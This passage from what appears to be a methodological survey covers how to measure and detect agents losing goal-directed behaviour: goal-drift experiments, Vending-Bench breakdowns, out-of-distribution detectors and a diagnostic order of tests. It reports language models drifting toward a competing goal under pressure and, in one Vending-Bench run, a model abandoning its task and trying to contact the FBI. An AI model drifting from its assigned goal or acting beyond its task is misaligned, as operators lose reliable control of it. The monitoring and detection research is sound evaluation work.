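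For language models, Hägele and colleagues usually took at least 30 samples per question. They found that incoherence rises with longer reasoning, but this could reflect harder questions, so they also compared answers to the same question. Answers with more reasoning than the median were substantially more incoherent than those with less, although their accuracy was similar. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but equally or more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the results were noisy. The method needs a known correct answer, because bias cannot be defined without one.

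### Drift towards another goal

Goal drift is a gradual move away from an assigned goal. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested it in a simulated investment fund, where a language model had to pursue either high profits or low emissions. They measured the share of available money the model invested in stocks that fitted its goal, and subtracted this from the share in a baseline run without outside pressure. If the share is 80% in the baseline and 60% in the test, the drift score is 0.2. They set negative scores to 0.

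The score measures how far the model has moved away from its goal, but not what it does instead. A model that puts the other 40% into stocks favoured by the competing goal scores 0.2, and so does one that leaves that money unspent. Only the first has clearly changed goals. Reporting the competing-goal share and the unspent share separately would help distinguish a change of goal from a loss of direction. Setting negative scores to 0 also inflates the average. If test and baseline runs differ only by chance, with the test share 0.1 higher in half the runs and 0.1 lower in the rest, the average score is 0.05 instead of 0.

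All four models drifted under pressure from emails and news articles to change course. With a simple statement of the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. Adding an instruction to ignore everything except the assigned goal reduced drift significantly in every case.

The same instruction was not enough to prevent drift when models first had to pursue profit as a temporary step and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases did not drift in 240 runs, even after 64 steps, and it had only a slight tendency to keep stocks it should have sold. The other models also drifted more by failing to sell than by buying the wrong stocks, which may reflect inertia more than a new goal.

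At the end of each run, Arike and colleagues asked the model what its goal was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated a competing goal, while GPT-4o mini stated one in a large majority of runs. This is some evidence that GPT-4o mini's high scores reflected a real change of goal.

They also tested what caused the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with one word repeated to the same total length, drift was much smaller in most cases, so distance from the original instructions was probably not the main cause. When they replaced the model's own messages in that phase with random text, drift increased with the number of random messages. They interpret this as suggestive evidence that the models were copying patterns from their earlier behaviour, though most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. However, a model that copied random text would make no investments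 and get the highest possible drift score without having adopted another goal.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so well that Arike and colleagues advise against using the test to compare later models.

### Breakdowns in long runs

All these kinds of failure can occur in a single long run. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had language models manage a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. They gave each model five runs of up to 2,000 messages and recorded its final net worth and the day it stopped selling anything.

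| Manager | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Average days until sales stopped | Share of run completed by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 82.2% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 80.3% |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 67 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 12.9% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned the most on average but sold nothing in its worst run. Every model failed in some runs and rarely recovered. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these failures and the point at which the model's context window filled up.

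In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as if its orders had arrived before they had, so its attempts to restock the machine failed. It then wrongly assumed that ten days without sales would end the business, looked for a support team that did not exist, and announced that it was closing down. When the daily fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI. Many of its later actions would have made sense if its initial mistaken belief had been true. By the end, however, the model was trying to report a problem instead of selling drinks. The day sales stopped marks the breakdown but doesn't establish whether the model lost direction, lacked ability or changed its goal.

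Later tests of this kind are longer. *AutoVend* (2026) describes a second version of Vending-Bench that lasts a simulated year and another version in which several agents compete. It also notes that it is hard to tell from final outcomes why agents fail, and that newer tests therefore track progress and trace gains and losses to particular actions.

### Agents trained on a single task

Some of these methods work less well for reinforcement-learning agents with one task and fixed weights. Researchers cannot ask such an agent to perform a subtask, but they can start it partway through its task. Suppose a maze agent reaches a door in 90% of test runs, and reaches the goal in 80% of runs that start at the door. If it used these abilities fully, it would succeed in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of complete runs. If it succeeds in 36%, and a random agent never does, its ability-conditioned score is 0.5.

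An agent without memory will act the same way at the door no matter how it got there. If it arrives in the same state as in the separate test, with enough time left, it will succeed in 72% of complete runs and score 1, even if most of its failures consist of wandering. The score can show unused ability only if the agent has memory or reaches the door in different states from those in the test.

Rotating or reflecting a grid is easy with any agent, but the results need a different interpretation when the agent has learned its goal instead of being told it. GPT-OSS-20B received written instructions to find the goal marker. An agent that has learned to go to (4,4) will keep going there after the rest of the grid rotates, so its success rate may collapse even though it remains fully goal-directed.

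Incoherence and drift depend on how the agent chooses its actions. A policy that always takes its most probable action in a deterministic environment does the same thing in every run, so its incoherence is 0 however it behaves. If the policy has no memory, it cannot drift by copying its earlier actions, although it can still pursue different goals in different states.

The distinction between mistaken beliefs and lost direction carries over best to reinforcement learning, since Taufeeque and colleagues' Sokoban probes have already decoded plans from a reinforcement-learning agent. An observer can also tell the two apart from behaviour alone. If the agent with the upside-down view starts at (2,2) with the marker at (2,4), it will see the marker below it and move steadily down, away from the marker's real position. If the marker is at (4,2), the agent will move right and reach it. An agent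 that had lost direction would not show this pattern.

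## Measuring the loss against a baseline and finding when it began

An agent can lose goal-directed behaviour only if it showed such behaviour before, so the obvious baseline is the same agent in its training environment, scored with the same measure and list of goals.

The two sets of episodes should also be equally difficult. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* found that the share of optimal moves fell roughly linearly with distance to the goal, up to about 20 steps. Once the researchers controlled for grid size and wall density, distance mattered mainly on the larger grids. An observer who compares 8-step training routes with 16-step test routes may therefore find a loss in an agent that has not changed.

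Shortest path length, the layout of walls and the agent's view of the goal should match. The time limit should be the same multiple of the shortest path, because a fixed limit leaves less room for mistakes on longer routes. Rotated or reflected training levels meet these conditions, but an agent that has learned to go to a fixed location may fail in them for that reason alone.

A random policy provides the other end of the scale. If S is the agent's average score and R is the random policy's, the share of the agent's lead that survives the shift is

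$$\text{retained} = \frac{S_{\text{test}} - R_{\text{test}}}{S_{\text{train}} - R_{\text{train}}}$$

Suppose an agent's success rate falls from 90% to 60% in a test environment where the goal is larger, which raises a random policy's success rate from 10% to 40%. The agent retains (60 − 40)/(90 − 10) = 25% of its lead over the random policy, although its success rate has fallen by only a third. If the best attainable score also differs between the two environments, the observer should first divide each lead by the best possible policy's lead in the same environment.

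### Totals and rates

Some scores, such as MEG, grow with episode length. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one, and a longer task gives more opportunity to collect it. With four actions, the maximum MEG is 11.09 nats for 8 moves and 110.9 nats for 80. An observer who compares totals could mistake a shorter episode for a less goal-directed one.

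Dividing by the number of moves corrects this. In the two-outcome version of MEG, A and B both score 0.69 nats per move for the old goal. The total is still worth reporting because it reflects the amount of evidence.

Dividing by the theoretical maximum can be misleading. B walks flawlessly to the old goal, yet its full MEG would be only 62% of that maximum. Dividing instead by the score of the best policy for the same goal gives 100%, and would also remove the fall in MEG that came from enlarging the goal in CliffWorld.

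### A paired comparison

Suppose an observer identifies the goal that best explains some earlier training episodes. The observer then starts the agent from ten places in a training maze and ten in a new maze, paired so that the shortest paths are equally long. The agent sees the whole maze each time. Its score is the share of its first 20 moves that lead towards the identified goal. A random policy scores 0.50 in both mazes.

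| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Test | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Fall | 0 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The falls have a standard deviation of 0.163, so the standard error of their mean is 0.163/√10 = 0.052. For ten pairs, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.26 standard errors either side of the mean, from 0.03 to 0.27. The agent's lead over the random policy has shrunk by a third, from 0.45 to 0.30.

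In pairs 2, 5 and 8 the agent did little or no better than random, and in the other seven it did almost as well as in training, so no single episode shows the average loss of one third. The observer should report the fall for each pair as well as the average, because an agent that occasionally loses goal-directed behaviour completely needs a different remedy from one that is always slightly worse.

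Such uneven falls also make the interval approximate. For its paired grids, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences and does not assume they are normally distributed. Here all nine non-zero differences are falls. If the change of maze had no effect, the probability of all nine having the same sign would be 2/2⁹, or 0.4%.

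The interval applies to one trained agent, so a claim about a training method needs results from several. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* used ten separately trained policies in each of six environments, and counted each policy, not each episode, as one observation. In a pilot with a single policy and a less careful baseline, giving a detector the agent's actions seemed to raise its AUC by 0.09, but the gain in the full experiment was 0.01.

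### Finding when the loss began

Suppose an agent heads for its goal for 20 steps, then oscillates between two cells for another 20, starting with a move away. Over the whole episode, 30 of its 40 moves lead towards the goal, a share of 0.75. An agent that made scattered mistakes throughout could have the same share.

At each step, the observer uses a moving window to calculate the share of the last few moves that were in the right direction, and raises an alarm if it is 0.6 or lower. The table gives the alarm's delay after step 20, and the chance that any one window would trigger an alarm for a healthy agent that makes 10% of its moves in the wrong direction.

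| Window | Delay | False alarm per window |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 moves | 3 moves | 5.2% |
| 10 moves | 7 moves | 1.3% |
| 20 moves | 15 moves | 0.04% |

Averaging a detector's scores over a longer window reduces noise but delays detection. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility* measured this trade-off on real detectors' scores. Averaging over 20 steps instead of using single-step scores raised the AUC from 0.929 to 0.969, but it also increased the detection delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps.

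If the episode is over, the observer can look for a change point instead. For every possible dividing step, the observer fits one rate of approach before it and another after it, then picks the division that makes the moves most probable. With a single rate of 0.75, the log probability of the 40 moves is −22.5 nats. The best division is after step 20, which raises it to −13.9 nats, with a rate of 1 before the division and 0.5 after it. The gain of 8.6 nats is partly due to trying 39 divisions, so the observer should run the same search on healthy episodes to see what gains occur by chance.

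A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, works while the episode is still running:

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the evidence from the latest move. If a healthy agent moves away from its goal 10% of the time and a lost one 50% of the time, a move away adds ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 and a move closer subtracts 0.59. An isolated mistake disappears from the total after three good moves, but in the oscillation every pair of moves adds 1.02.

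With a threshold of 4, the alarm comes 7 moves after the oscillation begins, and with a threshold of 7, it comes 13 moves after. If a healthy agent's mistakes are independent, the average wait for a false alarm is at least e⁴ ≈ 55 moves with the lower threshold and e⁷ ≈ 1,097 moves with the higher one.

A change point doesn't show why the behaviour changed. An agent that reaches its proxy goal at step 20 and has never learned what to do there could produce the same sequence, as may have happened to the CoinRun agents at the right-hand wall. The observer should therefore check what the agent had reached just before the change.

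Many scores also drift during normal episodes, as ensemble disagreement did in the tests by Mittag and colleagues. The most extreme case in those tests was a detector that measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart. Its AUC was 0.901 when the baseline was early steps, but 0.539 when the baseline was the same steps of normal episodes. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility*, 8 of 15 detectors falsely detected a disturbance in normal episodes. Adjusting the scores of the paper's own detector for their usual value at each step made its alarms come 16 steps earlier on average.

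Matching by time step is less suitable if the test route is longer. After 20 steps, an agent on a 20-step route has arrived, while one on a 40-step route is halfway. For measures of direction, matching episodes by the share of the route that remains may be better.

### Patterns that single steps do not reveal

The moves in D are unusual only as a sequence. Nasvytis and colleagues studied the same problem in observations. A smudge on a camera distorts many consecutive images in the same way, but a detector that checks one step at a time may not flag any of them.

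To test this, they added noise to simulated tasks throughout each episode. The noise was independent at each step until a random time, when it became correlated with its value one or two steps earlier, but its overall strength stayed the same. They applied it to the agent's observations in three tasks and to the state of the environment in two. They used three noise levels, which reduced reward by about 1%, 25% and 50%.

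The DEXTER detector takes the last 10 values of each observed quantity and calculates many statistics, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. An isolation forest then scores how unusual the statistics are. It repeatedly splits the training data at random and gives a high score to any case that a few splits separate from the rest. DEXTER averages the scores over all the quantities.

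DEXTER had the highest AUC in 17 of 18 settings with noisy observations and in 11 of 12 with a noisy state. On a series of pure noise it scored 0.89 and 0.83, while PEDM, a detector based on errors in predicting the next state, scored 0.51 and 0.50.

A second version, DEXTER+C, adds up the amounts by which DEXTER's scores exceed their usual average, as in a CUSUM. It detected the changes in pure noise after 19.8 and 28.0 steps on average. PEDM with the same summing step never detected them within the 200-step episode.

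The ranking reversed for large, sudden changes. When Nasvytis and colleagues severely altered the forces or actions in a pole-balancing task, PEDM had AUCs of 0.90 to 1.0, compared with 0.55 to 0.71 for DEXTER, and its cumulative version detected the change within three steps. They suggest combining the two approaches.

DEXTER+C's threshold is set so that 1% of normal episodes would trigger an alarm. However, the published algorithm resets the running total to zero whenever it becomes negative during the test, but not when setting the threshold. The total with resets is always at least as high as the total without them, so the real rate of false alarms may exceed 1%.

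DEXTER might detect oscillation, although it was not designed to detect lost direction, because an agent that moves back and forth produces a strongly correlated series of positions. That would need a separate test, and an agent on patrol would also produce such a series.

*DEEDEE* (2025) builds on DEXTER and aims to be faster and more scalable. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility* tested DEXTER on four kinds of fault in six environments, where its average AUC was 0.905. The paper's own detector, ACTI, had an AUC of 0.958. ACTI learns to predict each state from the previous one and vice versa, though a simpler version that only predicts forwards did about as well. DEXTER took roughly 10,000 times as long per step as ACTI. But the faults did not include changes in the correlation of noise, which DEXTER is best at detecting.

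In the same comparison, DEXTER took 46 steps on average to raise an alarm and DEXTER+C took 132, so accumulating evidence does not guarantee an earlier alarm. Part of the gap may come from DEXTER+C's threshold, which limited false alarms per episode instead of per step.

*Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a test based on how rewards at different steps of an episode normally vary together. The test can run before an episode ends, and it works with any score recorded during episodes, so an observer could apply it to the share of moves towards a goal.

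### Thresholds and rare failures

A low rate of false alarms per step can still mean a false alarm in almost every episode. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility* sets most of its thresholds so that about 5% of normal steps raise an alarm, or about 25 steps in a 500-step episode. An observer can limit false alarms per episode by recording the highest score in each normal episode and setting the threshold from those scores.

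An observer would need about 300 normal episodes in a row without an alarm to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of normal episodes trigger one.

False alarms matter more when failures are rare. Suppose an agent loses direction in 10 of 1,000 episodes, and a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the rest. It raises 9 true alarms and about 50 false ones, so only 15% of its alarms are correct. If it flagged only 1% of the rest, 48% of its alarms would be correct.

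Repeating each flagged episode and requiring a second alarm would raise the share to 77% if the errors were independent. They often aren't, because a detector that misclassifies a careful search as wandering will probably do so again when the episode is repeated.

Trying many goals also makes it more likely that one will fit by chance. With 25 candidate cells, keeping the overall chance of a false fit below 5% requires a limit of 0.2% for each cell. A random agent makes eight moves in a row towards a given cell 0.4% of the time, so even an episode like B, where every move is towards the goal, would not pass, though nine such moves in a row would. This correction is stricter than necessary for neighbouring cells, because most moves lead towards both or away from both. A more exact method is to search for the best goal in episodes from a random policy and see how well it usually fits.

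Choosing the goal with the highest score can make an agent appear to lose goal-directedness when it hasn't. Over eight random moves, the highest MEG score among four distant diagonal goals averages 0.87 nats, while the score for a goal chosen beforehand averages 0.54. An observer who picks the highest-scoring goal in the training episodes, and scores only that goal in the test, would conclude that a random agent had lost 0.33 nats of goal-directedness. The baseline should therefore come from training episodes that were not used to choose the goal.

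### Validating a detector

Researchers can test a detector on policies they have built to fail in a known way. Mittag and colleagues do something similar when they introduce faults at a known step, but their labels mark the fault and not the agent's response to it. To measure detection of lost direction, the test set should include policies that look aimless but are not, and policies that look confident but have no goal:

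| Constructed policy in the test | Lost direction? | Measure it may mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walks to the old goal | No | SPL |
| Searches a maze for a hidden goal | No | Revisit share |
| Patrols a required route | No | Net displacement ratio |
| Plans well from an upside-down view | No | Fit to goals at their true positions |
| Moves at random | Yes | Agents and devices, if the devices observe too little |
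| Repeats a two-cell loop with 99% confidence | Yes | Policy entropy |
| Heads for its goal, then wanders from step 21 | Yes, from step 21 | Any average over the whole episode |

All of these policies should pursue a goal competently in the training environment, so that there is goal-directed behaviour to lose. The last policy also makes it possible to measure the delay.

Results should be reported separately for each type of failure. Suppose a detector flags high policy entropy, and random walkers have higher entropy than every healthy agent while confident loopers have lower entropy than every healthy agent. If 90% of the failures are random walkers, the detector has an AUC of 0.9 but misses every loop. Choosing the threshold without one type of failure and then testing on that type would also show whether the detector works on failures its designers did not expect.

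*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility* suggests some further checks. The researchers chose the severity of each fault from its effect on the agent's trajectory before seeing any detector's results, so they could not favour levels where their own detector did well. They also confirmed that a fault of zero severity left the recorded episode unchanged. Even a detector that passes all these tests may do worse on trained agents, whose failures can be less clear-cut than constructed ones.

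### The measures side by side

The table gives the scores for the four small-grid episodes. It leaves out policy entropy and ensemble disagreement because they depend on the networks, not on the moves.

| Measure | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPL | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steps to test goal | 4 | more than 8 | more than 8 | more than 8 |
| Final distance to test goal | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
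| Net displacement ratio | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Revisit share | 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Reversal rate | 0 | 0 | 0.43 | 1 |
| Switch rate, corners (4,0) and (0,4) | 0 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Episode action entropy, bits | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Observed entropy given the cell, bits | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Last value estimate outside (4,4), critic trained on old goal | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Probability of an agent | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
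| Two-outcome MEG per move, test goal, nats | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-outcome MEG per move, old goal, nats | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Old goal fitted to another episode like B, total nats | 2.35 | 4.70 | −4.09 | −4.09 |

SPL, the net displacement ratio and the reversal rate together distinguish all four episodes, though not a required patrol from a faulty loop.

| Measure | What it needs | What it can detect out of distribution | What it confuses |
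| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPL, time to goal | Intended goal, shortest path | Failure to reach the intended goal | Wrong goal and no goal |
| Net displacement ratio | Positions | Movement that leads nowhere | Patrols and wandering; stuck controls and pursuit |
| Revisits, reversals | States and a cell size | Loops and dithering | Searches or patrols and faulty loops |
| Episode action entropy | Actions | A new mix of directions | A new route and a loss of direction |
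| Policy entropy | Action probabilities | Uncertainty about the next action | Equally good actions and confusion; confident loops and competence |
| Value estimates, prediction errors | Critic; rewards for the errors | Events the critic did not predict | A bad critic and a lost agent |
| Ensemble disagreement | Several networks or heads | Unfamiliar states | Unfamiliarity and failure; a shared proxy and competence |
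| Agents and devices | Goals, devices and their priors | Behaviour that fixed reactions predict better than goals do | Habits and mechanical rules; random movement and devices |
| MEG | Goals and a simulator | Moves that a goal no longer predicts | An unlisted goal and no goal; an easier goal and weaker pursuit |
| Fitted proxy goals | Candidates and varied test levels | Which wrong goal the agent pursues | An unlisted goal and no goal |
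| Ability-conditioned score | Separate tests of each ability | Abilities the agent fails to use | Weak pursuit and difficulty combining skills |
| Probes of the network | Internal activity with known labels | Mistaken beliefs behind a failure | Information the network contains and information it uses |

### An order of tests for a failed episode

The following order is a synthesis of the evidence on these measures, not an established protocol. It starts with explanations that would make a diagnosis of lost goal-directed behaviour wrong.

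1. Check that a competent agent could have reached the goal with the same view and time limit. If not, the failure is no evidence of a fault in the agent.
2. Score the intended goal and the likely proxies, using parameters fitted to other episodes. If the intended goal fits, look for a single slip or an obstacle. If a proxy fits, test it from a new starting point before calling the failure goal misgeneralization.
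3. If no goal fits the whole episode, look for a change point and for anything the agent had just reached. Score the parts before and after it separately.
4. If the agent repeats itself, find out whether the repetition has a use, such as searching, patrolling or gaining time to plan. Extra thinking steps can test the last of these.
5. Move the goal marker and see whether the agent's moves change in a consistent way. If they do, it may be pursuing the goal with a mistaken picture of its surroundings.
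6. Compare what remains with matched training episodes and a random policy. If the agent did much better than random in training but not in the test, classify the failure as a loss of direction relative to the listed goals. Otherwise, leave it unclassified.

The procedure has no separate step for policy entropy or ensemble disagreement because they mainly indicate uncertainty or unfamiliar states. They are more useful for choosing which episodes to examine first, as long as the observer also examines some episodes that score low on these measures.

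In the small grid, B gets as far as step 2, where the old goal fits all eight moves. C and D fit neither goal and have no obvious change point. The agent can see the whole grid, so it doesn't need to search, but D could still be a pause for planning if the agent has memory. Running D again with sampled actions would help identify the cause. If the agent soon leaves the loop and walks to a goal, the oscillation came from always taking the most probable action.
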